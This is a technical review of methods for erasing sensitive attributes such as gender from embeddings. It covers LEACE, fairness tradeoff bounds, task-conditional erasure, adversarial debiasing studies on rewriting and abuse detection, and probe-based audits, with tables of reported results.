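Here x is an embedding and μ is the mean of all embeddings. The matrix W whitens the embeddings, giving every direction the same variance and removing correlations between directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x.

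With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies. Writing δ for μ₁ − μ₀,

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how strongly x resembles group 1 rather than group 0, and LEACE subtracts the fraction times the difference between the means from x. If the groups differ on average in only one number, LEACE replaces that number with the best linear estimate of it from the others. A simpler method would set the number to a constant and lose whatever else it encoded. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant shift) achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change.

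LEACE has no balance weight because it makes the smallest change that achieves removal, whereas the dual objective balances removal against the size of the change. The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the formula, because the groups' means will differ slightly in new data.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT embeddings of short biographies, with gender as the attribute and profession as the task. After erasure, logistic regression, a linear classifier, predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in the rate of correctly recognised professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. About two-thirds of the improvement disappeared, even though a linear classifier still could not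 predict gender better than chance.

LEACE gives no protection against nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other content, unless the designer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an embedding could encode the attribute cryptographically, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the code. They also leave open whether gradient descent could learn to encode an attribute nonlinearly when a constraint prevents linear encoding. The dual objective trains a deep network by gradient descent, so this could happen there too.

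### The price of equal decision rates

Completely removing an attribute that is correlated with the content also removes some of the content. For example, knowing that the subject of a biography is a nurse makes it more likely that the subject is a woman, so no embedding can perfectly preserve occupation without revealing something about gender.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated a minimum cost. Suppose that a share p₀ of one group and p₁ of the other truly belong in the positive class. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, it gives both groups positive decisions at the same rate r. It must then make mistakes for at least |p₀ − r| of the first group and |p₁ − r| of the second. Whatever the value of r, these add up to at least the difference between p₀ and p₁:

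error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Their example is a dataset from the 1994 US census, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 19.7 percentage points. If the classifier gives 20% of each group a positive prediction, it must be wrong about at least 11.0% of men and 8.7% of women. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates this as a bound on individual groups, at least one of which must have an error rate of at least half the difference, or 9.85% here.

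The bound applies to any representation and any classifier, so it covers sentence embeddings and the dual objective. An embedding with no leakage forces parity on every decision that depends only on it, so the bound on error applies to those decisions. The bound assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If past discrimination shaped those labels, some of the "errors" may be improvements.

If parity is only approximate, the minimum falls by the remaining gap between the groups' positive rates. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the census data against a co-trained adversary, giving the adversary different weights:

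| Weight on the adversary | Gap in positive rates | Minimum sum of errors | Measured sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 removed most of the gap and added 0.020 to the errors. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 0.065 but narrowed the gap by only 0.004. The minimum error that the theorem allows rises by only 0.004 over that second increase, so demographic parity does not explain most of the extra errors.

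### Two kinds of guardedness that conflict

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an organisation shares embeddings for one permitted task. The task label itself may reveal the attribute. Suppose a set of biographies covers only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The difference between these shares, β in the paper, is 0.6.

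They measure leakage with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Using profession alone as the score, a woman outranks a man if she is a nurse and he is a surgeon, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie with a probability of 0.32. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. In general, the task label alone gives

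AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

Anyone who knows people's professions can reach this figure without the embeddings. He and colleagues argue that the leakage that matters is the extra information the embedding gives about people with the same task label.

A linear eraser has two possible goals. Global guardedness requires women and men to have the same mean embedding overall. Task-conditional guardedness requires female nurses to have the same mean as male nurses, and female surgeons the same mean as male surgeons. He and colleagues prove that if β is not zero, an embedding can satisfy both only if nurses and surgeons also have the same mean, which removes the linear signal for the task.

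To prove this, let m₁ be the mean embedding of nurses and m₀ that of surgeons. If women and men in the same profession have the same mean embedding, the women's overall mean is 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and the men's is 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. The difference is 0.6(m₁ − m₀), or β(m₁ − m₀) in general. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀.

A made-up linear score for "nurse" shows what global erasure does instead. Before erasure, the score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon, so its average is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. One way to equalise the averages is to subtract 0.6 from every woman's score:

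| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | −0.6 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are now 0.2. But among nurses, you can now infer gender from the score, which you couldn't before. The score is also worse at the task for the two largest groups, female nurses and male surgeons, because the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

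Nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. He et al. also prove that if an embedding is fully independent of the attribute, any score computed from it that still carries information about the task must depend on the attribute among people with the same task label. The result requires only that β is not zero.

### An eraser that works within each task label

He and colleagues propose dropping global guardedness as the goal. Their task-conditional version of LEACE calculates how the embedding varies with the attribute separately within each task label, then removes the resulting directions, of which there are at most two. In the nurse example, it would leave the scores at 1 and 0. Fitting it requires data labelled with both the task and the attribute, but the resulting formula is the same for everyone and needs no labels when the organisation applies it to new embeddings. The remaining linear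 association with the attribute is exactly what the task signal implies.

They tested the method on image embeddings. Their main case used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was detecting a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. The two were strongly associated (β ≈ 0.77), so the diagnosis alone gave an AUROC of 0.886 for the tube. These are the results for their main encoder:

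| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The last row shows that the embeddings still revealed something beyond the diagnosis after LEACE. An auditor who looked only at all patients together might miss this, because LEACE had brought the AUROC for the tube below 0.886. The same auditor would rate the task-conditional eraser as leakier than LEACE, although the two were nearly equal among patients with the same diagnosis. The conditional eraser avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear classifier.

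Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which neither eraser is designed to prevent. To isolate the linear part, He and colleagues fitted both erasers on the embeddings they then attacked. After LEACE, a linear classifier that knew the diagnosis reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After the conditional eraser, it was at chance (0.502 and 0.483). A small neural network still reached 0.740 and 0.655 respectively across both diagnoses. The conflict in the theorem is therefore real but accounts for only a small part of what an attacker could learn.

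Another published defence subtracts the average difference between the groups from every embedding, much like subtracting 0.6 from every woman's score. It made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUROC from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944.

The second test used photographs of celebrities and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with |β| ranging from 0 to 0.684. Across four encoders, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage among people with the same task label. It reduced the performance of linear classifiers only a little when the attributes were weakly associated, and more when they were strongly associated. Using only the original embeddings, He and colleagues predicted the part of this loss that came from comparing people in different groups, with an R² of 0.92 to 0.96.

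The conditional eraser reduced that loss by about two-thirds in the most strongly associated third of the pairs. In the least associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Across all 85 pairs, the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The radiograph results are stronger, but they come from a single pair of labels, and each run had only about 100 patients with a tube and no collapsed lung for fitting the eraser.

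The proofs use only the means and covariances of vectors, or their probability distributions in the nonlinear case, and assume nothing about images. The formula 1/2 + |β|/2, the conditional eraser's guarantee on its fitting data, and the conflict between the two kinds of guardedness therefore hold for sentence embeddings with a binary task and a binary attribute. The measured leakage and costs may not carry over, since they depend on how an encoder arranges its vectors. The cost prediction also assumes normally distributed scores with equal variances, which would need checking on text. Belrose and colleagues' results on biographies are consistent with the theory, because gender was linearly guarded but the retrained classifier still treated women and men in the same profession differently.

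### Which losses are unavoidable

If the attribute and the rest of the content are independent, none of these results implies an unavoidable loss. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) assume this independence in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* when they prove that an autoencoder can, in an ideal case, remove an attribute completely and keep everything else. When the attribute and the content are associated, Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to any method that achieves parity, and the conflict that He and colleagues describe applies to any method that equalises the groups' means. A designer can calculate both β and the difference in base rates from the labelled data before choosing a method.

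For linear classifiers, the direction that an eraser removes can also determine how much content is lost. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed SPLINCE, an eraser that preserves the embedding's covariance with the task label. They proved that a linear model retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions whether it is retrained on SPLINCE's output or LEACE's.

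Training against a detector can damage the embeddings in ways that none of these theorems requires, such as the overshoot at λ = 0.5 in the two-dimensional example. A detector can also respond to something other than bias. If most of the "biased" sentences in its training data are about childcare, it may learn to recognise that topic, and the encoder will then remove information about childcare whether or not that makes gender harder to predict.

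How a method measures content also affects how much is lost. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An earlier method that also achieves linear guardedness, but ignores correlations between the numbers in an embedding, raised it to 3.24, so more than half of the increase it caused was avoidable.

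Another weakness of the dual objective's content loss is that it weights every direction equally. Changing the "mothers" embedding from (6, 3, 2) to (6, 0, 0) removes both traces of gender and keeps all the shared content, and the cosine with the original is 0.86. Changing it to (1.9, 3, 2) instead keeps both traces of gender and loses about two-thirds of the shared content, but the cosine is also 0.86.

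## Experiments that train against a frozen classifier

The theorems set a minimum on how much content is lost when an attribute is removed, but they don't predict how much more a trained encoder will lose. Three studies from 2020 to 2023 offer evidence on this, each training sentence embeddings against a pretrained classifier while penalising lost content. Tokpo and Calders rewrote gendered text, Mai and colleagues turned negative reviews into positive ones, and Park and Cho tried to make an abuse detector treat tweets about women and men alike.

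### Rewriting comments and reviews

Tokpo and Calders tested their whole rewriting system on about 1,000 biased sentences from Jigsaw comments and 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews by women. The target class was "neutral" for the Jigsaw sentences and "male" for the Yelp sentences, and λ was 0.5 for both.

Tokpo and Calders used three automatic measures. Transfer accuracy is the share of rewritten sentences that the grader, a BERT classifier separate from the frozen bias detector, places in the target class. They put the grader's accuracy at 85% for Jigsaw and 80% for Yelp. Content preservation is the cosine between the SBERT embeddings of the original and rewritten sentences, multiplied by 100. They measured fluency by perplexity, using a simple language model that predicts each word from the four before it. A perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing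 among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better.

The comparison covers six earlier systems. Delete-only removes words typical of the original class and writes a new sentence from the rest. Delete-and-retrieve also borrows words from similar sentences in the target class. B-GST and G-GST are versions of these two built on GPT, an early generative language model. The cross-aligned autoencoder compresses the whole sentence into a vector and writes a new one from it. The back-translation system translates the sentence into another language and back, then compresses and rewrites it in the same way. Tokpo and Calders ran this last system only on Yelp.

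| | Jigsaw content | Jigsaw perplexity | Jigsaw transfer (%) | Yelp content | Yelp perplexity | Yelp transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 100 | 12.51 | 0.08 | 100 | 11.39 | 17.8 |
| Delete-only | 97.47 | 363.64 | 92.3 | 98.70 | 41.03 | 33.8 |
| Delete-and-retrieve | 97.50 | 242.33 | 71.7 | 98.25 | 57.73 | 30.9 |
| B-GST | 96.73 | 1166.4 | 10.1 | 95.94 | 141.81 | 23.9 |
| G-GST | 99.11 | 621.50 | 38.8 | 97.28 | 70.24 | 21.0 |
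| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 95.60 | 795.58 | 83.7 | 98.48 | 43.78 | 32.1 |
| Back-translation | – | – | – | 95.49 | 63.33 | 68.8 |
| Tokpo and Calders | 99.71 | 76.75 | 88.1 | 99.05 | 45.17 | 43.2 |

The 0.08 for unchanged Jigsaw text is probably a fraction, meaning 8%, because 0.08% of 1,000 sentences is less than one sentence.

On Jigsaw, the system had the best content and fluency scores, and only Delete-only had a higher transfer accuracy. On Yelp, it again had the best content score, but rewriting raised the share of reviews that the grader attributed to men by only 25 percentage points, from 17.8% to about 43%. Tokpo and Calders had expected this task to be harder, because a review often contains no single word that reveals its author's gender.

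The content scores are hard to interpret. Every system scored above 95, even those that rewrite the whole sentence from a compressed vector, and the paper gives no baseline score for unrelated sentences. The Yelp outputs averaged 99.05, although some clearly changed the meaning. In the published samples, a place worth the extra money "to stay here" became one worth the "damn money to eat here", and a reviewer's boyfriend became a wife.

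SBERT is also used twice, first to initialize the latent-content encoder and then to score the content of the results. The system therefore starts with an embedding space closely related to the one used to score it, unlike the other systems. This advantage may be small, since the system copies most of each sentence anyway, but scoring with a different encoder would have ruled it out.

Transfer accuracy can be misleading too, because the grader makes mistakes on real text. It correctly classified 82.2% of the women's original reviews. If its overall accuracy of 80% comes from equal numbers of reviews by women and men, it correctly classified only about 78% of the men's. In that case, when a system scores above 78%, the grader labels its output male more often than it does men's own reviews. The same calculation for Jigsaw suggests that the grader correctly classified between 70% and 83% of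 real neutral comments, depending on the mix of classes and on how one reads the 0.08, compared with 88.1% for the rewritten comments.

### Removing the debiased embedding

The system has several components, so these results don't show what the dual objective contributed. Tokpo and Calders tested two reduced versions. One leaves out the debiased embedding ẑ and fills each blank using only the surrounding words. The other also leaves out the pretrained classifier that pushes the decoder towards words of the target class during training.

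| | Jigsaw content | Jigsaw perplexity | Jigsaw transfer (%) | Yelp content | Yelp perplexity | Yelp transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.71 | 76.75 | 88.1 | 99.05 | 45.17 | 43.2 |
| Without ẑ | 99.69 | 98.87 | 93.4 | 96.62 | 45.72 | 84.2 |
| Without ẑ or the output check | 99.70 | 98.68 | 93.4 | 96.89 | 41.84 | 41.0 |

On Jigsaw, adding ẑ made the text more fluent but left the content score almost unchanged. It also lowered transfer accuracy by 5.3 points, meaning that the grader classified more sentences as biased. Deleting the biased words and filling the gaps with a model trained on neutral text was enough to get sentences classified as neutral without ẑ, so the 88.1% is not evidence that ẑ is free of bias.

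Oddly, an embedding trained to be neutral made the output less neutral. The output check can't explain this on Jigsaw, because removing the check changed almost nothing there.

One possible explanation is that ẑ carries bias back into the sentence. The decoder was trained to restore hidden words from z, the original embedding, so it is good at picking up traces of them. If ẑ still has a trace of "mothers" that the detector missed, the decoder may use it to restore "mothers" or insert another gendered word. Training the decoder only on neutral sentences reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because some of the "neutral" Jigsaw comments may contain gendered words.

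The ẑ term may also keep the replacement closer to the original meaning, and the grader may penalise this. One Jigsaw comment complains about an article "disparaging women as idiots". The full system replaces "women" with "them", whereas both reduced versions replace it with "muslims". A grader trained to detect gender bias may well classify the "muslims" version as unbiased, although it insults a different group. Here ẑ improved the text in a way that transfer accuracy would not reflect.

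The mismatch between training the decoder on z and then using it with ẑ seems a less likely cause. That mismatch should make the decoder's choices more erratic and the text less fluent, but perplexity was lower with ẑ.

Two simple experiments could have helped to separate the first two explanations. Training a probe on ẑ would show how much gender information it still contains, and feeding z to the decoder in place of ẑ would show whether the dual objective changes the text. Tokpo and Calders report neither experiment. Their ablation removes the whole embedding, not just its debiasing, so none of their figures isolates the effect of the dual objective.

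The Yelp results have a different cause. Tokpo and Calders gave the output check a weight of 0.7 on Yelp and 0.3 on Jigsaw. With the check but no ẑ, transfer accuracy rose to 84.2%, above the estimated 78% for men's real reviews, and content fell to 96.62. Without the check, transfer accuracy was only 41.0%. The check seems to have pushed the decoder towards words that produce the desired classification whether or not they fit the sentence, and ẑ seems to have prevented this. But the full system's transfer accuracy was only 2.2 points above the version with neither component. Its main benefit on Yelp was a content score 2.2 points higher.

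The two versions of the paper disagree about which variant produced the worst replacements. In the January 2022 version, Tokpo and Calders say that the system without ẑ usually replaced words typical of women with "pistol". In the published version's sample outputs, the variant without ẑ or the output check produces "i did not buy the pistol !", while the variant that lacks only ẑ produces "life insurance". The January account fits the numbers better, because repeatedly inserting one word that the classifier associates with men would explain the jump to 84.2%. However, both variants had similarly low content scores, so both may have made replacements of this kind.

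Tokpo and Calders report results only for λ = 0.5, not for the other settings they tried, so readers can't tell whether a smaller λ would have kept more content at the same transfer accuracy. They also give a single figure for each result, with no repeated training runs, and leave human evaluation to future work.

### Writing the whole sentence from the embedding

Mai and colleagues provide a harder test of content, because their system copies nothing from the original sentence. They first trained an autoencoder to restore sentences that had random words deleted, and then froze it. A small network changes the embedding of a negative review, and the frozen decoder writes a new review from the changed embedding. Content missing from that embedding is therefore likely to be missing from the new review.

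Only the small network learns to change the sentiment. It trains on the weighted sum of a cosine loss and a frozen classifier's loss described earlier, with "positive" as the target class.

These two losses alone would allow embeddings that the decoder can't use. The decoder was trained only on embeddings of real sentences, which occupy a small region of the space called a manifold. Take the embedding (6, −1, 2) from the earlier three-number example. The made-up detector gives it a total of −5, which is safely neutral. Multiplying the embedding by ten gives (60, −10, 20), with a total of −23. The cosine with the original embedding stays the same and the neutrality loss falls, so the combined loss improves. But if no real sentence has an embedding that long, the decoder was never trained to turn it into text.

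Mai and colleagues therefore add a realism loss. A discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's embeddings of real sentences from those that the small network has changed, and the loss penalises the small network when the discriminator succeeds. Unlike the sentiment classifier, which is frozen, the discriminator is trained in alternation with the small network.

The small network also adds a learned offset to the original embedding instead of computing a new one, so training starts close to the embeddings of real sentences. Sentiment results dropped markedly without the realism loss. In a separate experiment on simplifying sentences, this loss raised one measure of quality by up to 23%, but its weight strongly affected the results and needed tuning.

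#### Sentiment and content on Yelp

For the sentiment experiment, Mai and colleagues trained on about 177,000 negative and 267,000 positive sentences from Yelp reviews and tested only the change from negative to positive. They scored the results with a separate classifier that was 97.8% accurate on real reviews, which makes their transfer accuracy more reliable than Tokpo and Calders'. They measured content preservation with self-BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that the output shares with the input and gives 100 for an exact copy.

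They compared the system with two methods that edit embeddings without training a network. One subtracts the average embedding of negative sentences and adds the average of positive ones. The other is the gradient editing of Wang, Hua and Wan, which follows the sentiment classifier's gradient separately for each sentence. The table gives each method's results at its most accurate setting. Time in the table is the extra computation per sentence, relative to the trained network.

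| Method | Positive after the change (%) | Self-BLEU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 96.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient editing | 94.9 | 10.8 | 70 |
| Trained network, then gradient editing | 93.1 | 18.1 | 2,820 |
| Trained network | 87.1 | 22.1 | 1 |

The trained network kept about twice as much of the original wording as gradient editing, but 12.9% of its outputs were still not positive, compared with 5.1% for gradient editing. These settings lie at different points on the trade-off between sentiment and content, so the table alone doesn't show which method is better. Mai and colleagues describe the two as close over the whole range. The trained network's clearest advantage is speed. Checking and correcting each sentence afterwards raised the accuracy to 93.1%, but required a very large amount of computation.

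The highest self-BLEU was 22.1, so the outputs shared little wording with the originals. Some of this change is necessary, since a positive review needs different words than a negative one, and some may come from the small autoencoder.

#### What the balance weight does

Mai and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five balance weights, from 0.1 to 0.99. Higher weights made more reviews positive and preserved less of their wording. The sample outputs show how unevenly this happens:

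- "I will never be back" became "i will be back" at a weight of 0.5, and the change cost only one word.
- A complaint about "really slow and lazy service" was still negative at 0.9. At 0.95 it became praise for "really great and and awesome service".
- A disappointed customer who could not use a birthday gift was still disappointed at 0.5. At 0.95 the output was "definitely disappointed that i could use my birthday gift!", which has lost the "not" but is hardly positive.
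- A complaint about an empty cash register area ended, at 0.99, as "the cash area was great and her and the staff is awesome!"

No single weight suits all of these sentences. A weight of 0.5 was enough for the first, but the second needed 0.95. In the earlier two-dimensional example, 0.5 pushed the embedding well past the neutral point. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on the classifier, the losses and the text, so Tokpo and Calders' choice of 0.5 could lie almost anywhere on a curve like this one.

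#### The benefit of freezing the autoencoder

The simplification experiment gives direct evidence about freezing the autoencoder, not a bias detector. Mai and colleagues had 296,402 pairs of ordinary and simplified English sentences, so they needed no attribute classifier. They measured quality with BLEU, which here compares the output with human-written simplifications.

A model trained from scratch scored 3.6. Training all of the pretrained autoencoder further gave 5.4, and adding the small network between encoder and decoder gave 10.5. Freezing the autoencoder and training only that network raised the score to 23.3. The paper's own method, which also freezes the autoencoder but compares embeddings instead of words during training, reached 34.7 and needed less than half as much time per pass through the data.

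The pretrained model that kept training fitted its training data better than the frozen one but did worse on new sentences. Mai and colleagues conclude that it partly forgot what it had learned in pretraining. The same could happen when Tokpo and Calders use the dual objective, since they retrain a whole BERT encoder. Their frozen reference encoder only pulls the new embeddings towards the old ones and can't stop the retrained encoder from forgetting. Training a small network on top of a frozen encoder would be safer if the result carries over from the small recurrent networks that Mai and colleagues used.

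They also found that labelling only 10% of the Yelp sentences worked almost as well as labelling all of them, as long as the autoencoder had been pretrained on all of the text. This is useful for debiasing, where labelled examples of bias are often scarce.

### Removing gender from an abuse detector

Abuse detectors sometimes flag harmless sentences such as "you are a good woman" because they contain a gendered word. Park and Cho wanted to produce an embedding that would prevent this, rather than generate text. They started with fBERT, a version of BERT trained further on offensive tweets, and used an autoencoder to compress its embedding from 768 numbers to 400.

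Three networks shape the compressed embedding. A gender discriminator predicts whether the tweet contains male or female terms, an abuse classifier predicts whether it is abusive, and a decoder reconstructs the original embedding. The gender labels come automatically from lists of words such as "king" and "queen". The discriminator is not trained on tweets without gendered terms, but the decoder still reconstructs their embeddings, which protects their content.

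According to the paper's text, Park and Cho first train the discriminator and the abuse classifier, then freeze both and randomise the gender labels. The embedding then has to change until the discriminator can no longer favour either gender. The pseudocode is less clear, because it updates several networks in every batch and shows no separate phase with a frozen discriminator. If the discriminator did keep learning, the results would be evidence about co-trained adversaries, not frozen classifiers.

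#### Accuracy and error gaps

Park and Cho tested the method on four Twitter datasets: Founta and OLID, which cover abusive language in general, and Waseem and CMSB, which focus more on sexism. They measured accuracy with the AUC (the same measure as the AUROC above), expressed as a percentage. They measured bias by adding up the absolute differences between each gender's error rate and the overall rate. For example, if the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless tweets overall, 6% of those about women and 4% of those about men, the false-positive gap is 1 + 1 = 2 percentage points.

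They also built a second version of each dataset from the tweets with gendered terms, adding a copy of each tweet with the gender swapped. Any gap on these data comes from the gendered words, because the tweets are otherwise the same. Each cell below gives the result for fBERT before and after debiasing.

| Tweets | AUC | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, original | 93.8 → 93.7 | 2.32 → 1.87 | 3.71 → 3.44 |
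| OLID, original | 84.1 → 82.3 | 0.63 → 0.33 | 3.47 → 0.20 |
| CMSB, original | 96.5 → 95.1 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 9.54 → 3.21 |
| Waseem, original | 90.8 → 90.5 | 1.57 → 0.45 | 9.35 → 3.85 |
| Founta, swapped | 92.3 → 92.8 | 0.26 → 0.07 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| OLID, swapped | 83.9 → 82.7 | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| CMSB, swapped | 94.7 → 94.3 | 0.06 → 0.02 | 3.01 → 0.02 |
| Waseem, swapped | 86.7 → 86.5 | 0.39 → 0.08 | 0.94 → 1.42 |

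All eight gaps shrank on the original tweets, and the AUC fell by at most 1.8 points. The large falls in the false-negative gaps for OLID, CMSB and Waseem are the strongest results in the study. On the swapped tweets, six gaps shrank, but the false-positive gap for OLID and the false-negative gap for Waseem grew.

Many of the gaps on the swapped tweets are too small to mean much. Most of the false-positive gaps that Park and Cho report for swapped Founta data are multiples of 0.0654 percentage points, as one would expect if each group had about 1,530 harmless tweets. One extra mistake would then change the gap by that amount, and the fall from 0.26 to 0.07 would mean that the difference between the groups shrank from four misclassified tweets to one.

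The method also worked better on some kinds of tweets than others. On Founta, it reduced the gaps for sexist comments and for tweets that mention occupations associated with one gender. Park and Cho report poor results for gender-related spam and for tweets with LGBT-related words. Their word lists contain no LGBT-related terms, so the discriminator had no labels for learning that kind of bias.

#### What the decoder and the discriminator contribute

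Park and Cho removed one component at a time on Founta. Without the decoder, the AUC fell from 93.9 to 50.3, which is no better than guessing. This is surprising because the abuse classifier should have kept information about abuse in the embedding even without the decoder. The false-positive gap also rose from 1.84 to 20.2 and the false-negative gap from 3.46 to 18.3. A detector that guessed at random would make mistakes equally often for both genders, so the predictions made without the decoder may still have depended on gender when they no longer depended on abuse. These results look more like failed training than an effect of removing gender. They show that the content loss was necessary in this design, but not how much content is at risk when training works.

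Removing the gender discriminator had a much smaller effect. On this dataset, training against it reduced the false-positive gap by about a quarter, from 2.50 to 1.84, and did not change the AUC or the false-negative gap.

Park and Cho also varied the adversarial ratio, the discriminator's weight relative to the decoder and the abuse classifier:

| Adversarial ratio | AUC | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | False-positive gap, swapped tweets |
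|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9 | 2.50 | 3.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 94.1 | 1.41 | 3.97 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 93.9 | 1.84 | 3.46 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 93.7 | 1.92 | 3.46 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 2.21 | 3.26 | 0 |

Increasing the pressure to hide gender did not steadily reduce bias. On the original tweets, the false-positive gap was smallest at a ratio of 0.5 and grew at higher ratios, while the false-negative gap was largest at 0.5. The AUC hardly changed, so there is no sign of the usual trade-off with accuracy. Park and Cho conclude that users have to find a suitable ratio by repeating the experiment on their own data.

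The pattern may be irregular partly because real tweets about women and men differ in topic and tone as well as in gendered words, so a detector can make more mistakes on one group even if it ignores those words. At a ratio of 2, the false-positive gap on the swapped tweets was zero, meaning that replacing male terms with female ones no longer changed the error rate, but the gap on the original tweets was still 2.21. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, since the differences are small.

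### Newer embedding models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a current text embedding model against a frozen bias classifier together with a content loss, so the direct evidence for the method still comes from BERT-era encoders and small recurrent networks. Recent work uses parts of the design but replaces the frozen classifier.

Simai and colleagues keep a content loss but drop the classifier. They train an autoencoder on a language model's embeddings and penalise a statistical measure of dependence between the compressed embedding and the attribute. This measure is zero only if the two are independent, at least with unlimited data, so it has no fixed decision boundary for the encoder to exploit. Their decoder also receives the attribute as a separate input, so it can reconstruct the original embedding even if the compressed one contains no gender information. This avoids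 the conflict built into the dual objective.

Other methods train the classifier, or discriminator, alongside the encoder. *TEA* (2026) retrains the text encoders of image generators this way to remove concepts such as explicit content, an artist's style or particular celebrities. Much like the dual objective, its loss has one weight for fooling a discriminator and another for preservation. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) removes the attribute with a formula instead of a classifier and measures content by cosine similarity to the original embedding, as Tokpo and Calders do.

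The study closest to current practice is *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026). It tests nine embedding models, including two from OpenAI, on 24,000 synthetic CVs. A network on top of the fixed embeddings learns to score candidates while a co-trained adversary tries to predict their gender. Before any adversarial training, classifiers using the embeddings and other CV data identified gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. Removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies lowered this to between 74.5% and 80.2%. Accuracy was highest with OpenAI's larger model in both cases. After the removal, it was lowest with averaged word vectors, the oldest method tested. If richer embeddings generally contain more indirect clues to gender, there would be more clues for a frozen classifier to miss in a current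 model than in BERT.

*Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (Shardlow, 2025) is a modern counterpart to Mai and colleagues' simplification experiment. It used SONAR, a frozen multilingual encoder and decoder with embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Decoding an unmodified embedding preserved the sentence's meaning and reading level well. A small network then learned to turn the embeddings of complex sentences into those of simple ones. On a standard test set, it lowered the reading level from US school grade 11.7 to 8.3, close to the 8.2 of human simplifications. But it scored only 40.8 on a measure of how well a system keeps the words that human editors keep, compared with 58.1 for both a conventional rewriting model and GPT-3.5. The experiment involved no bias and no attribute classifier, but it suggests that a better autoencoder alone won't prevent the loss of content, because Shardlow's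 system lost much of it when the network changed the embedding.

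## Audits that train a new classifier on the debiased embedding

The experiments with frozen classifiers mainly tested what a later component did with the embeddings, such as rewriting a review or flagging a tweet, whereas an audit tests the embeddings themselves. The auditor freezes the debiased encoder, runs labelled sentences through it, trains a probe to predict the protected attribute from the embeddings, and measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.

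The embedding fails the audit if the probe beats guessing by more than luck could explain. With 10,000 test sentences split evenly between two groups, a probe that guesses will score between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time, so a score of 53% is evidence of leakage. One successful probe is enough to show that the attribute is still there, but a pass is weaker evidence that it is gone. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) points out that a probe may also fail because it is too weak or badly trained.

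### Elazar and Goldberg's audit of tweets

Elazar and Goldberg audited encoders they had trained against a co-trained adversary. Each encoder was a small recurrent network that learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment (happy or sad) or whether it mentioned another user. Each experiment used about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, with both sets balanced so that guessing would score 50% on the task and on the attribute.

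By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every experiment. The researchers then trained a probe with the same design as the adversary. The table shows the probe's accuracy on encoders trained without and with the adversary, followed by accuracy on the task.

| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary (%) | Probe, with adversary (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
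| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
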